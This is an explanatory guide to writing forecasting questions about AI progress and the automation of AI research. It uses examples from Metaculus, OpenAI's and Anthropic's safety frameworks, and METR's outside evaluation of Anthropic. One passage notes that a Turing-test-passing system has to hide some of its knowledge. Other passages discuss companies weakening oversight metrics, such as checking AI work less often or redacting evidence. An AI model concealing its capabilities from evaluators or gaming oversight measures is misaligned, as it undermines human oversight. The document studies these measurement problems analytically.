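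A threshold is badly set if nearly everyone already knows which side of it the answer will fall on. The guide's example is asking whether world investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion in 2020. An extreme threshold can also change what a question measures. If the question is "When could AI do 100% of jobs?", a few obscure occupations may delay the date by years, whereas asking about 99.999% of jobs would give a much earlier one.

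AI can also pass a sensible threshold quickly. When AI Digest opened its survey on 30 November 2024, the record on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. A yes-or-no question set at 20%, ten times the record, would have looked ambitious. OpenAI announced a score of about 24% in December, while people were still filling in the survey. The survey asked for a number instead of a yes or no, so the question remained usable, although many of the early forecasts did not. Another approach is to ask about two levels of difficulty. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores pairs of forecasts, each with one task that the author thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%.

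Forecasters may score best by giving an answer they don't believe. In the second half of 2026, the forecast on a Metaculus question about whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI was 1%. Suppose a forecaster really believes 10%. Forecasters can receive a score only if humans survive, in which case the answer is No, and a forecast of 1% gets a better Brier score (0.0001) than a forecast of 10% (0.01). The 1% forecast may be sincere, but the scoring favors a low number whatever forecasters believe. Questions about an intelligence explosion have a milder version of this problem, because people who expect one soon may not care about points awarded after it.

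### Metaculus's weakly general AI question

A question that has been open for years shows how these failures develop. Anthony (2020) posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, one of the best-known AI questions, on Metaculus on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early version, which requires a single system to meet four criteria, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. The text does not explain each choice, but the criteria cover quite different abilities.

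| Requirement | Ability it covers | How it aged |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Open conversation with judges trying to expose the machine | The prize no longer exists, so someone has to organise an equivalent test |
| Score 90% or more on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Common sense, since grammar alone does not give the answer | Relatively easy for language models |
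| Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Reading and mathematical reasoning | Hard to verify for models trained on huge amounts of web text; Metaculus later dropped the ten-exam limit |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Learning a task from limited experience | Earlier training on similar games is allowed, and developers have little reason to try |

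The system must also be "unified", which means, for example, that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees in the game. This prevents a developer from meeting the criteria by combining four specialised programs.

The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, has turned out to be the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, in which four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a person. The program had to fool half the judges to win silver. According to the article, this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, so judges can concentrate on any weakness they find.

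The format would also fail a perfect imitation nearly a third of the time. If judges couldn't distinguish the program from a person, each could only guess, and the chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 11/16, or about 69%. The criteria don't define "reliably" passing. More capability doesn't always help, because a program that instantly gives the exact population of Norway looks less human than one that doesn't know it. A very capable system therefore has to hide some of its knowledge.

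After the first Loebner Prize competition, Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The competition last ran in 2019, without judges. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. The weakly general AI question avoided this outcome because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize. Metaculus administrators have read this as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, since transcripts show judges using Winograd schemas. This reading is sensible, but it makes the first two criteria overlap.

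The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the median forecast was 3 September 2027 and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. About a year earlier the median had been 17 October 2027, and by the middle of 2026 Metaculus users had pushed it back to June 2028. The forecast barely moved overall, even though AI became much more capable over that period. One likely reason is that the question could resolve through a trivial pathway, in which a company builds a qualifying system with existing technology. *Is weakly general AI already possible* includes the suggestion that, if a company such as OpenAI could already do this, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about when it was worth the company's while.

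Critics also object that passing a list of narrow tasks does not show that a system is general. A developer could train one large model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and satisfy the "unified" clause with a system no better than before at anything else. Defenders reply that the Turing test is not narrow, because judges can ask about anything, and that nobody seems to have trained a model this way. They can also say that a list can be checked, since people who disagree about whether a system is "generally intelligent" can still agree on whether it explored 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

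The critics are right that the criteria do not define general intelligence, and the question's title makes this easy to forget. The reply is still a good reason to use a list of tasks, as long as forecasters don't read it as a definition. A more basic problem for claims about an intelligence explosion is that none of the four tasks involves AI research. Anthropic's progress in automating its own research, for example, does not count toward resolving the question.

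Metaculus has a stricter version, usually called the strong AGI question. It demands a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and Longterm Wiki has a summary of the other three requirements:

- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent;
- averaging 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solving 90% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

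A demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Brockman's remark about AGI would not count, because it did not mention the criteria. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, which copies the wording, a committee made up of the question's author and two experts can also settle it by majority vote.

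The median forecast for strong AGI moved from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 in the second half of 2026. People disagree about whether even this version is demanding enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with very little trading, put the chance at 76% that its author would find it absurd to call the system that meets the criteria AGI. For forecasting an intelligence explosion, the criteria may instead be too demanding, because an AI that could do all AI research but could not assemble a model car would not meet them.

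These problems carry over to other questions. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. If the starting point resolves late because nobody ran a Turing test, the measured interval will be too short.

### When the source changes

The Loebner Prize faded over several years, but a company can withdraw a measure overnight, as happened with the one behind a question in AI Digest's survey. The question asked whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a model had reached at least a High risk level for persuasion, before any safeguards. The ratings came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, which at the time covered four kinds of risk, including persuasion. The question had a public source, a named threshold and a deadline, so it would have passed most checks for clarity.

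OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the old version and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The survey question was never resolved, so respondents could not learn whether their median forecast of 40% was good.

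Three companion questions relied on the same framework. Two, on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, had already resolved Yes because OpenAI reported the relevant ratings before April. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the third, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Ambiguous because the new framework tracked these risks differently. It eventually resolved Yes because, according to Epoch AI, a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to meet the old definition of High, which included helping people who have basic training create such a threat.

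That resolution is reasonable, but it follows the question's purpose more than its wording, which asked for a rating from OpenAI. It was possible because people could still look for the capability that the old definition described. A writer can make such a resolution easier by copying the full definition into the criteria and stating whether evidence under a successor policy counts. This might not have been enough for persuasion, because someone would still have had to test the models and publish the results.

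The question could also have resolved No if OpenAI dropped the category. That rule always produces an answer, but it changes what the forecast means. Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would drop persuasion before giving any model a High rating, and a 40% chance of a High rating otherwise. The correct forecast would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, and a reader who didn't know about the rule would take it as a lower estimate of the models' persuasive power. Annulling the question avoids this distortion but leaves every forecast unscored. If the measure seems likely to disappear, it is better to name a second source that the company does not control.

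A source can also keep publishing while the meaning of its numbers changes. The same survey asked for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. xAI then acquired the social network X, adding revenue unrelated to its AI products. The organisers decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately, which respondents could not have known when they answered.

### Three drafts of one claim

The claim "AI will be improving itself by 2028" is too ambiguous to resolve. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and "improving itself" could mean anything from a coding assistant fixing a bug in its own training software, which already happens, to an intelligence explosion.

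The first draft adds a date and an event:

> Will a leading AI company announce before 1 January 2028 that its AI is improving itself?

A resolver can now look for an announcement by a clear deadline. But the question is now about what companies say AI does rather than what it does, and companies have commercial reasons to make the announcement early or avoid making it. "Leading" and "improving itself" are still undefined, and resolvers could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* already resolves the question.

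The second draft replaces the loose phrase with a published threshold:

> Will OpenAI report before 1 January 2028 (UTC) that one of its models has reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement, as defined in its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025?

This question is much easier to resolve. Because it cites a dated version of the framework, OpenAI cannot change the answer by rewriting the definition. OpenAI could still stop rating models in this category, as it did with persuasion. The question is also now limited to capability, and it covers only OpenAI, so it could resolve No even if there were an intelligence explosion at Anthropic.

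The third draft asks about the effect on AI progress and takes the measurement away from the companies:

> Will an outside evaluator estimate that, over any three months ending before 1 January 2028, AI progress at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind was at least three times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI's contribution to research?

It needs several rules:

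- The evaluator must have had access to the company's internal data and must publish the estimate before 1 July 2028.
- METR's estimate decides the answer. If METR has published none for a company, an estimate by a government AI institute with similar access can replace it.
- "Mainly" means that the evaluator attributes more than half of the increase in speed to AI.
- If the evaluator gives only a range, the resolver uses its midpoint.
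- Any qualifying estimate that meets the threshold resolves the question Yes. If there are estimates for all three companies covering the last three months of 2027 and none meets it, the answer is No. In all other cases, the question is annulled.

The threshold is three because METR has already estimated a speed-up of about two at Anthropic, and a question set at two might only test whether METR repeats its finding. The rule about AI's share keeps the question from resolving Yes just because a company bought more chips. The extra six months allow time for an evaluation of late 2027 to be published.

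The last rule is probably the weakest part of this draft. One company with a fast result is enough for a Yes, but a No requires outside evaluations of all three. Unless companies usually grant access, the question will mostly resolve Yes or be annulled, and forecasters will learn to give high probabilities whatever they believe about AI. Counting missing estimates as No would remove this bias, but a company could then bring about a No by keeping evaluators out. It would be better to limit the question to one company that has already agreed to regular evaluations, although this would again leave out the others.

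Even with that repair, the question leaves out much of the original sentence. It doesn't test whether AI improves "itself", because people could still choose every experiment while AI made them three times as productive. It also doesn't test whether each improvement helps produce the next, because a temporary tripling would count. Those parts of the claim need separate questions, since adding more conditions to this one would make a Yes harder to reach and a No harder to interpret.

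## Questions about the automation of AI research

Questions about automation concern how much AI research work is done by AI, whether or not this speeds up progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, most of which companies would have to collect themselves. Toner and colleagues list the indicators from their workshop and mark those that seem easiest to collect and most valuable.

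Both lists include tests of what AI can do, such as coding benchmarks, and signs of what companies use it for. The tests give earlier warning because a capability has to exist before anyone can adopt it. The signs from inside companies reflect real work, but they change only after the automation has happened.

Even a perfect measure of automation could be a poor predictor of future progress. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does almost everything except set the direction of research. Automating that last activity might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

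### Share of code written by AI

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic's 80% figure covers lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The news site The Decoder put the higher number in its headline. A question about whether Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code could resolve either way, depending on which figure the resolver used.

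Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from programs that generate code automatically. A rough calculation supports this. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before, so the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times their previous total. Few people could write 60% more code by hand while also directing Claude, so much of the remainder is probably not handwritten.

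Other companies measure AI's share of their code differently. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. According to the article *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that OpenAI's share was similar to Anthropic's, but his figure was for code that models had authored or co-authored. A person may have done most of the work on a co-authored change, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies.

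### Code output per person

The eightfold rise in code per engineer comes from the same Anthropic article. The article gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while *RSI Is the New AGI* uses the first quarter of 2023. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives about the same multiple. Including 2025 would lower the multiple, because output had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of that year.

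"Per person" also needs a definition. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. The average may fall if salespeople start making small changes with Claude's help, even though nobody is less productive, and it may rise if occasional contributors stop.

The Cobb-Douglas estimate that eight times the code means a labour uplift of only about 2.8 comes from an analysis that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR; the assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree. Kwa also checks what happens if code can replace other research work more or less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes. The more general formulas are

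labour uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

increase in code output = g^σ / (labour uplift)^(σ − 1)

As before, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, set at one half. The speed-up g is how many times faster they now code per hour, and σ measures how easily code substitutes for other work, with Cobb-Douglas as the case σ = 1. Outsiders know neither g nor σ. They do know that output rose eightfold, so for each value of σ they can solve for the rest:

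| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move most of their time into that other work. To produce eight times as much code in the remaining hours, they must be coding extremely fast, and the time this frees keeps the uplift close to 2.8. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same output.

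The assumption of a fixed mix of coding and other work, which gave an uplift of 1.8, does not fit these data. If it held, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, so most of the extra code from an eightfold rise would be surplus.

The estimate is this stable only because output happens to have risen about eightfold. The effect of σ almost cancels when output is e² (about 7.4) times its old level. At 50 times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 13.5 with σ at 2. Code output therefore becomes a worse guide to research output as code output rises, and a question about a 50-fold increase would be hard to interpret even if it resolved unambiguously.

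All of this treats new code as equivalent to old code, which it probably isn't. Kwa considers several reasons:

- AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. Under reasonable assumptions about the difference, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI (a 95% confidence interval from only ten developers). With a factor of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.
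- Researchers may produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.
- Some people may code more simply because it has become fun.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI gives no help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, 2.8 would become 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 on labour and no change in compute, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.7 times faster. This is far below eight, and the 1.7 figure is only as reliable as the weights used to calculate it.

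### Work done with only high-level supervision

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision as of August, up from 1% five months earlier. This measure comes closer to what people usually mean by automation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) uses the looser term "leads", which could include projects that people supervise closely.

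By Kwa's account, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, yet in March 2026 it was doing only 1% of the research and development with so little supervision. A forecaster who used the share of code to measure autonomy would have greatly overestimated it that month. Toner and colleagues rate the size and sophistication of delegated tasks as one of the most valuable indicators. They suggest tracking how often people review the work or step in, and the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author.

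The main difficulty is that AI changes how much work there is. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff said 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise. Suppose a company's researchers used to complete 100 tasks a month and still do, while AI now completes another 35 on its own. AI's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%, although it has replaced no human work. Its share would also be 26% if it had taken over 26 of the original 100 tasks. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless.

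That goes too far, because extra work can still speed up research if it is worth doing, and a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is hard to dismiss as dashboards and tidying up. But converting the 26% into a labour uplift requires knowing how Anthropic weights tasks and how much of the work is new.

How much a company supervises its AI is also partly a choice. Staff in the earlier survey said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, meaning they did not need to check the result. A company in a hurry could stop checking work that still needs it, which would raise its figure even if its AI had not improved.

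### Researchers' time, headcount and compute

Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their day. AI would sort what is on their screens into categories such as debugging code, designing experiments, prompting an AI assistant and reviewing its output. A shift from doing research tasks to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

These records would also help to interpret Anthropic's code figures by showing which row of the table above applies. If researchers still spend about half their time coding, faster coding can keep raising their output. If coding has dropped to 17% of their time, they have already had most of the benefit, and even instant coding would raise the uplift only from 2.75 to 4.

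The records would miss thinking done away from a computer. They could also be hard to interpret, because a researcher whose AI needs constant correction and one who manages twenty capable agents might both spend the whole day on "AI interaction". As AI improves further, the time people spend directing it could fall, and less AI interaction could then indicate more automation.

Headcount seems simpler, and Chan and colleagues think companies could report it with little effort. They would leave out sales, legal and product staff and break the total down by team. A fall would suggest that fewer people can do the same research, but automation may well raise headcount first. As long as AI cannot do some essential part of the work, the people who can do it become more valuable, and a company has reason to hire more of them. Toner and colleagues add that in a fast transition employees could be sidelined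 before hiring and firing patterns change. They suggest looking at who companies hire. If a company laid off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists, that would probably mean it expects AI to take over the engineering soon.

For spending, Chan and colleagues propose the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / all research and development spending × 100

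The capital share of a company's research spending should rise as AI takes over work and money moves from salaries to chips, but it also rises when the company trains a bigger model. If a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. Doubling the compute budget for a larger training run raises the share to 89% with no automation. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly feasible, whereas Toner and colleagues do not single out spending or employment patterns as especially feasible or valuable. For forecasting, the second view seems right, because compute budgets are growing so fast for other reasons that we should expect the capital share to rise even without automation.

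Knowing what the compute is used for would be more informative. If the share that runs AI agents for a company's own researchers grows relative to the share that serves customers, automation is a likely explanation. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI with how much goes to those designed mainly by people. This would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research judgment, which none of the code measures capture. More efficient models could hide growing automation, though, because the same AI work would need less compute.

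### Who controls the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies they describe. A company may overstate automation to look advanced to investors, or understate it for fear that a government will intervene. It can also change how it reports a figure without intending to mislead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as attributing a "large majority" of merged code to Claude. That phrase is too vague to resolve a question about whether the share had passed 85%.

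| Measure | Publisher | How it could stop or change | Trivial way to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Anthropic; looser statements from Google and OpenAI | The company replaces a percentage with a phrase, or starts to count scripts | Have AI write long or unnecessary code |
| Code output per person | Anthropic | The company picks a new baseline or a new definition of "contributor" | Split work among many small programs that repeat the same code |
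| Work done with only high-level supervision | Anthropic, since September 2026 | The company redefines "high-level" or counts different work | Check AI's work less often |
| Researchers' time | No regular publisher; the software still needs building | Staff object on privacy grounds, or the company redraws the categories | Require everyone to use AI tools |
| Headcount | Companies have exact records; outsiders can estimate from LinkedIn | The company moves researchers into product teams | Replace employees with contractors |
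| Compute as a share of research spending | No regular publisher, though Anthropic has released a snapshot of its compute allocation | The company shifts costs between research and serving customers | Train one larger model |

Outside evaluators solve only part of this problem. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. It is therefore safer to base a question on an evaluator's headline estimate than on the internal data behind it.

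### Indirect measures in an expert survey

Forecasters who can't rely on company data may use public proxies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave of its regular expert panel, conducted from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The organisers designed the wave to collect forecasts of whether AI-driven improvements in AI development would lead to an explosion of capabilities, but some of the proxies they chose track that mechanism better than others.

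The closest question is about the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Strong coding is probably necessary for automating AI research, but the benchmark, like most, leaves out the messy tasks that research often involves. One reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points and the 14% forecast amounted to solving two. The organisers also change the problems over time, so a later score might not be comparable.

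Junior hiring is a weaker proxy. The panel forecast the share of new hires at 15 top technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. That share had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7% at the time of the forecast, and the median expert expected it to stay close to 7% through 2040. Most jobs at these companies have nothing to do with AI research, and some panellists cited the wider economy as a cause. The share had also already halved before Claude was doing more than 1% of Anthropic's research with so little supervision, though AI coding assistants could still explain part of the fall.

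The third proxy was the valuation of top AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected it to reach $20 million by the end of 2030, a rise of roughly 7% a year. The ratio would rise if AI replaced staff, but also if investors became more enthusiastic or a company outsourced its support team. Experts also forecast when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2032. It would be more striking evidence that AI can replace employees, but a firm that owns one valuable asset and hires contractors could qualify, and none of the three would need to do AI research.

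The capacity of very large data centres is the measure least closely tied to the automation of AI research. The International Energy Agency put it at 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the median expert forecast was 92 by the end of 2030, within the agency's range of 62 to 108. Companies are building data centres to serve customers as well as to do research, so people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't can make the same forecast. Capacity is more useful for checking whether extra chips could explain a speed-up in AI progress.

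### The 26% figure as a forecasting question

A forecaster interested in the supervision measure might start with "Will AI do most of Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027?" A better version asks for a number:

> What percentage of Anthropic's internal AI research and development did AI complete with only high-level supervision in June 2027, according to figures published before 1 October 2027?

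A yes-or-no threshold would be hard to choose because there are only two data points. If the share of work done by AI keeps rising in a straight line from 1% in March 2026 through 26% in August, it reaches 76% in June 2027. If instead the odds of AI doing a given piece of work keep growing by the same factor each month, the share is above 99% by then. It could level off at 40% if the remaining work is harder to hand over to AI. A numerical question is useful in all three cases.

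The criteria would include these rules:

- The question reproduces Anthropic's September 2026 definitions in full, including how it weights different pieces of work.
- If the definitions have changed, a new figure counts only if its publisher also recalculates the August 2026 share and gets between 21% and 31%.
- If an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal records publishes a different figure, the evaluator's figure decides.
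- A range resolves at its midpoint. Phrases such as "a large majority" do not count.
- If nobody publishes a figure for June, the resolver uses the nearest month from April to August. If there is none, the question is annulled.

The recalculation rule lets Anthropic improve its method without ruining the question, since a new method that gives about the same answer for August 2026 is probably measuring roughly the same thing. The evaluator rule has a reasonable chance of mattering because Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and have them monitor metrics like this one.

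None of these rules accounts for the extra work that AI creates. A second question could do so by using a fixed basket of work, much as a consumer price index uses a fixed basket of goods. The basket would contain the kinds of work that Anthropic's researchers did in August 2026, weighted by the hours they spent on each, and the question would ask how much of that work AI could be left to do a year later. The 35 extra tasks in the earlier example would then not count. The basket would also miss any new work that people had taken on since, so it should supplement the published share. An evaluator would have to be willing to collect the data.

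Forecasters would also have to account for a change of policy. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow development, so a low figure in June 2027 could reflect a deliberate slowdown.

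## Questions about faster AI progress

Automation does not necessarily speed up progress, so questions about acceleration compare how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before. A precise question needs a unit of progress, a baseline period and a multiple. If the claim is about AI improving AI, the question also needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused the acceleration.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress for a pilot survey in August 2025. Anthropic's safety policy defines a doubling. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks collecting evidence at Anthropic relevant to whether that doubling had happened.

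### A threefold acceleration before 2029

For the pilot, METR and the institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the probability that effective compute would grow at least three times as fast as it had before. Specifically, it would have to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024.

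Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation. Suppose a company trains a new model with twice the computation of its previous one, using improved algorithms that need half as much computation for the same performance. The old algorithms would have needed four times the previous model's computation to match the new model, so effective compute has risen fourfold. Under the definition, a hypothetical team using the old algorithms would have about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

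Effective compute grows by a multiple each year, so tripling the pace means cubing that multiple. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Over six years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9⁶, or about 530,000. To fit the same growth into two years, it must grow 729-fold each year. If training compute still grows threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency must grow 243-fold. Since 243 is 3⁵, each year must bring five years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

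The question could also miss an acceleration that comes late in its two-year window. If progress continued at its old pace until the middle of 2028, it would have to be nine times as fast for the rest of the year for the question to resolve Yes. The question could easily resolve No even if an intelligence explosion began that autumn.

Nobody can measure effective compute directly over such a range. Researchers have often compared models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but perplexity misses improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length. No single benchmark can compare models of very different ability either, because the weaker model fails every task or the stronger one passes every task. In the pilot, a panel of experts would therefore use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

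This panel is hypothetical, so forecasters had to imagine its verdict, and a resolver in 2029 would have to recruit a real panel. Its members would need to estimate how much computation it would have taken to build a 2028 model with 2026 algorithms, because running the experiment would be far too expensive. The baseline would be no easier to estimate, since the language models of early 2018 had almost no economic value to compare. The definition makes the question much clearer to forecasters, but it does not give them a reliable way to find out who was right.

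METR's short summary of the question also differs from the criteria. In the summary, the acceleration results from AI matching top human researchers, but the criteria don't mention a cause, so acceleration from a sudden increase in the supply of chips would count. As an example of threefold acceleration, the summary describes repeating the past three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, in one year. If progress in those years was faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, the criteria set a lower bar than this example. METR found signs in the participants' written reasoning that they had interpreted the concepts differently.

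The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. They thought improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate rapidly.

The organisers then asked how certain results would change these forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This closed most of the gap between the groups, and nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. Neither group expected to learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose research problems take about a day. Many participants already expected AI to do this by 2027. One participant put the chance at 50% or more, partly because the tasks are few and fixed, so companies would end up training for them even without meaning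 to.

An outcome that forecasters already expect cannot change their forecasts much. This may also be why the experts hardly reacted to the hypothetical about month-long projects. They reacted much more to one in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

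Each of these medians is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest of eight experts' answers, so one expert changing their mind can move it by several points. METR treats the results as only suggestive and notes that participants disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions.

The pilot also asked about four possible consequences, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. Resolving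 the acceleration question as Yes would therefore settle little of their disagreement about the consequences.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces a 2024 definition of the threshold for one such capability, which used much the same unit and baseline as the pilot. AI would meet the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected one year of growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model equal to two years of average growth between early 2018 and early 2024.

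In March 2025 Anthropic separated this threshold from one for automating the work of entry-level researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required, at a minimum, that a model that could cause such an acceleration be secured against theft by state-level adversaries.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, allows two routes to a single threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

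- Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The doubling holds against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
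- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, which uses the growth rates from the calculation above, effective compute that used to grow ninefold a year would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic cautions in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

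This version deals with causes much better than the 2024 one, under which a surge in chip spending could have met the numerical test. It is worse as a forecasting question in other ways. It doesn't specify a measure of aggregate capabilities or dates for the baseline. The 2024 definition referred to the world's most capable model, but the new one leaves open whether the progress has to be Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. "Expect" has no time limit, so a doubling that Anthropic expects several years from now could qualify.

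The standard of proof also varies, since the sentence that introduces dramatic acceleration refers to reasons that "likely" relate to automation, while the detailed condition requires only that the link be "plausible". The detailed condition probably takes precedence, because it spells out when Anthropic would consider the acceleration to have occurred. Someone writing a question about the threshold would still do better to copy only that condition.

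A company can also change the thresholds in its policy. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to modify or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a technical but seemingly harmless way. Even if a question cites a dated version of the policy, as in the OpenAI draft above, the old wording can still be read generously.

### What METR measured

METR's assessment is the most serious attempt so far to find out whether such an acceleration has happened. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models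 for free, mostly to analyse the data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

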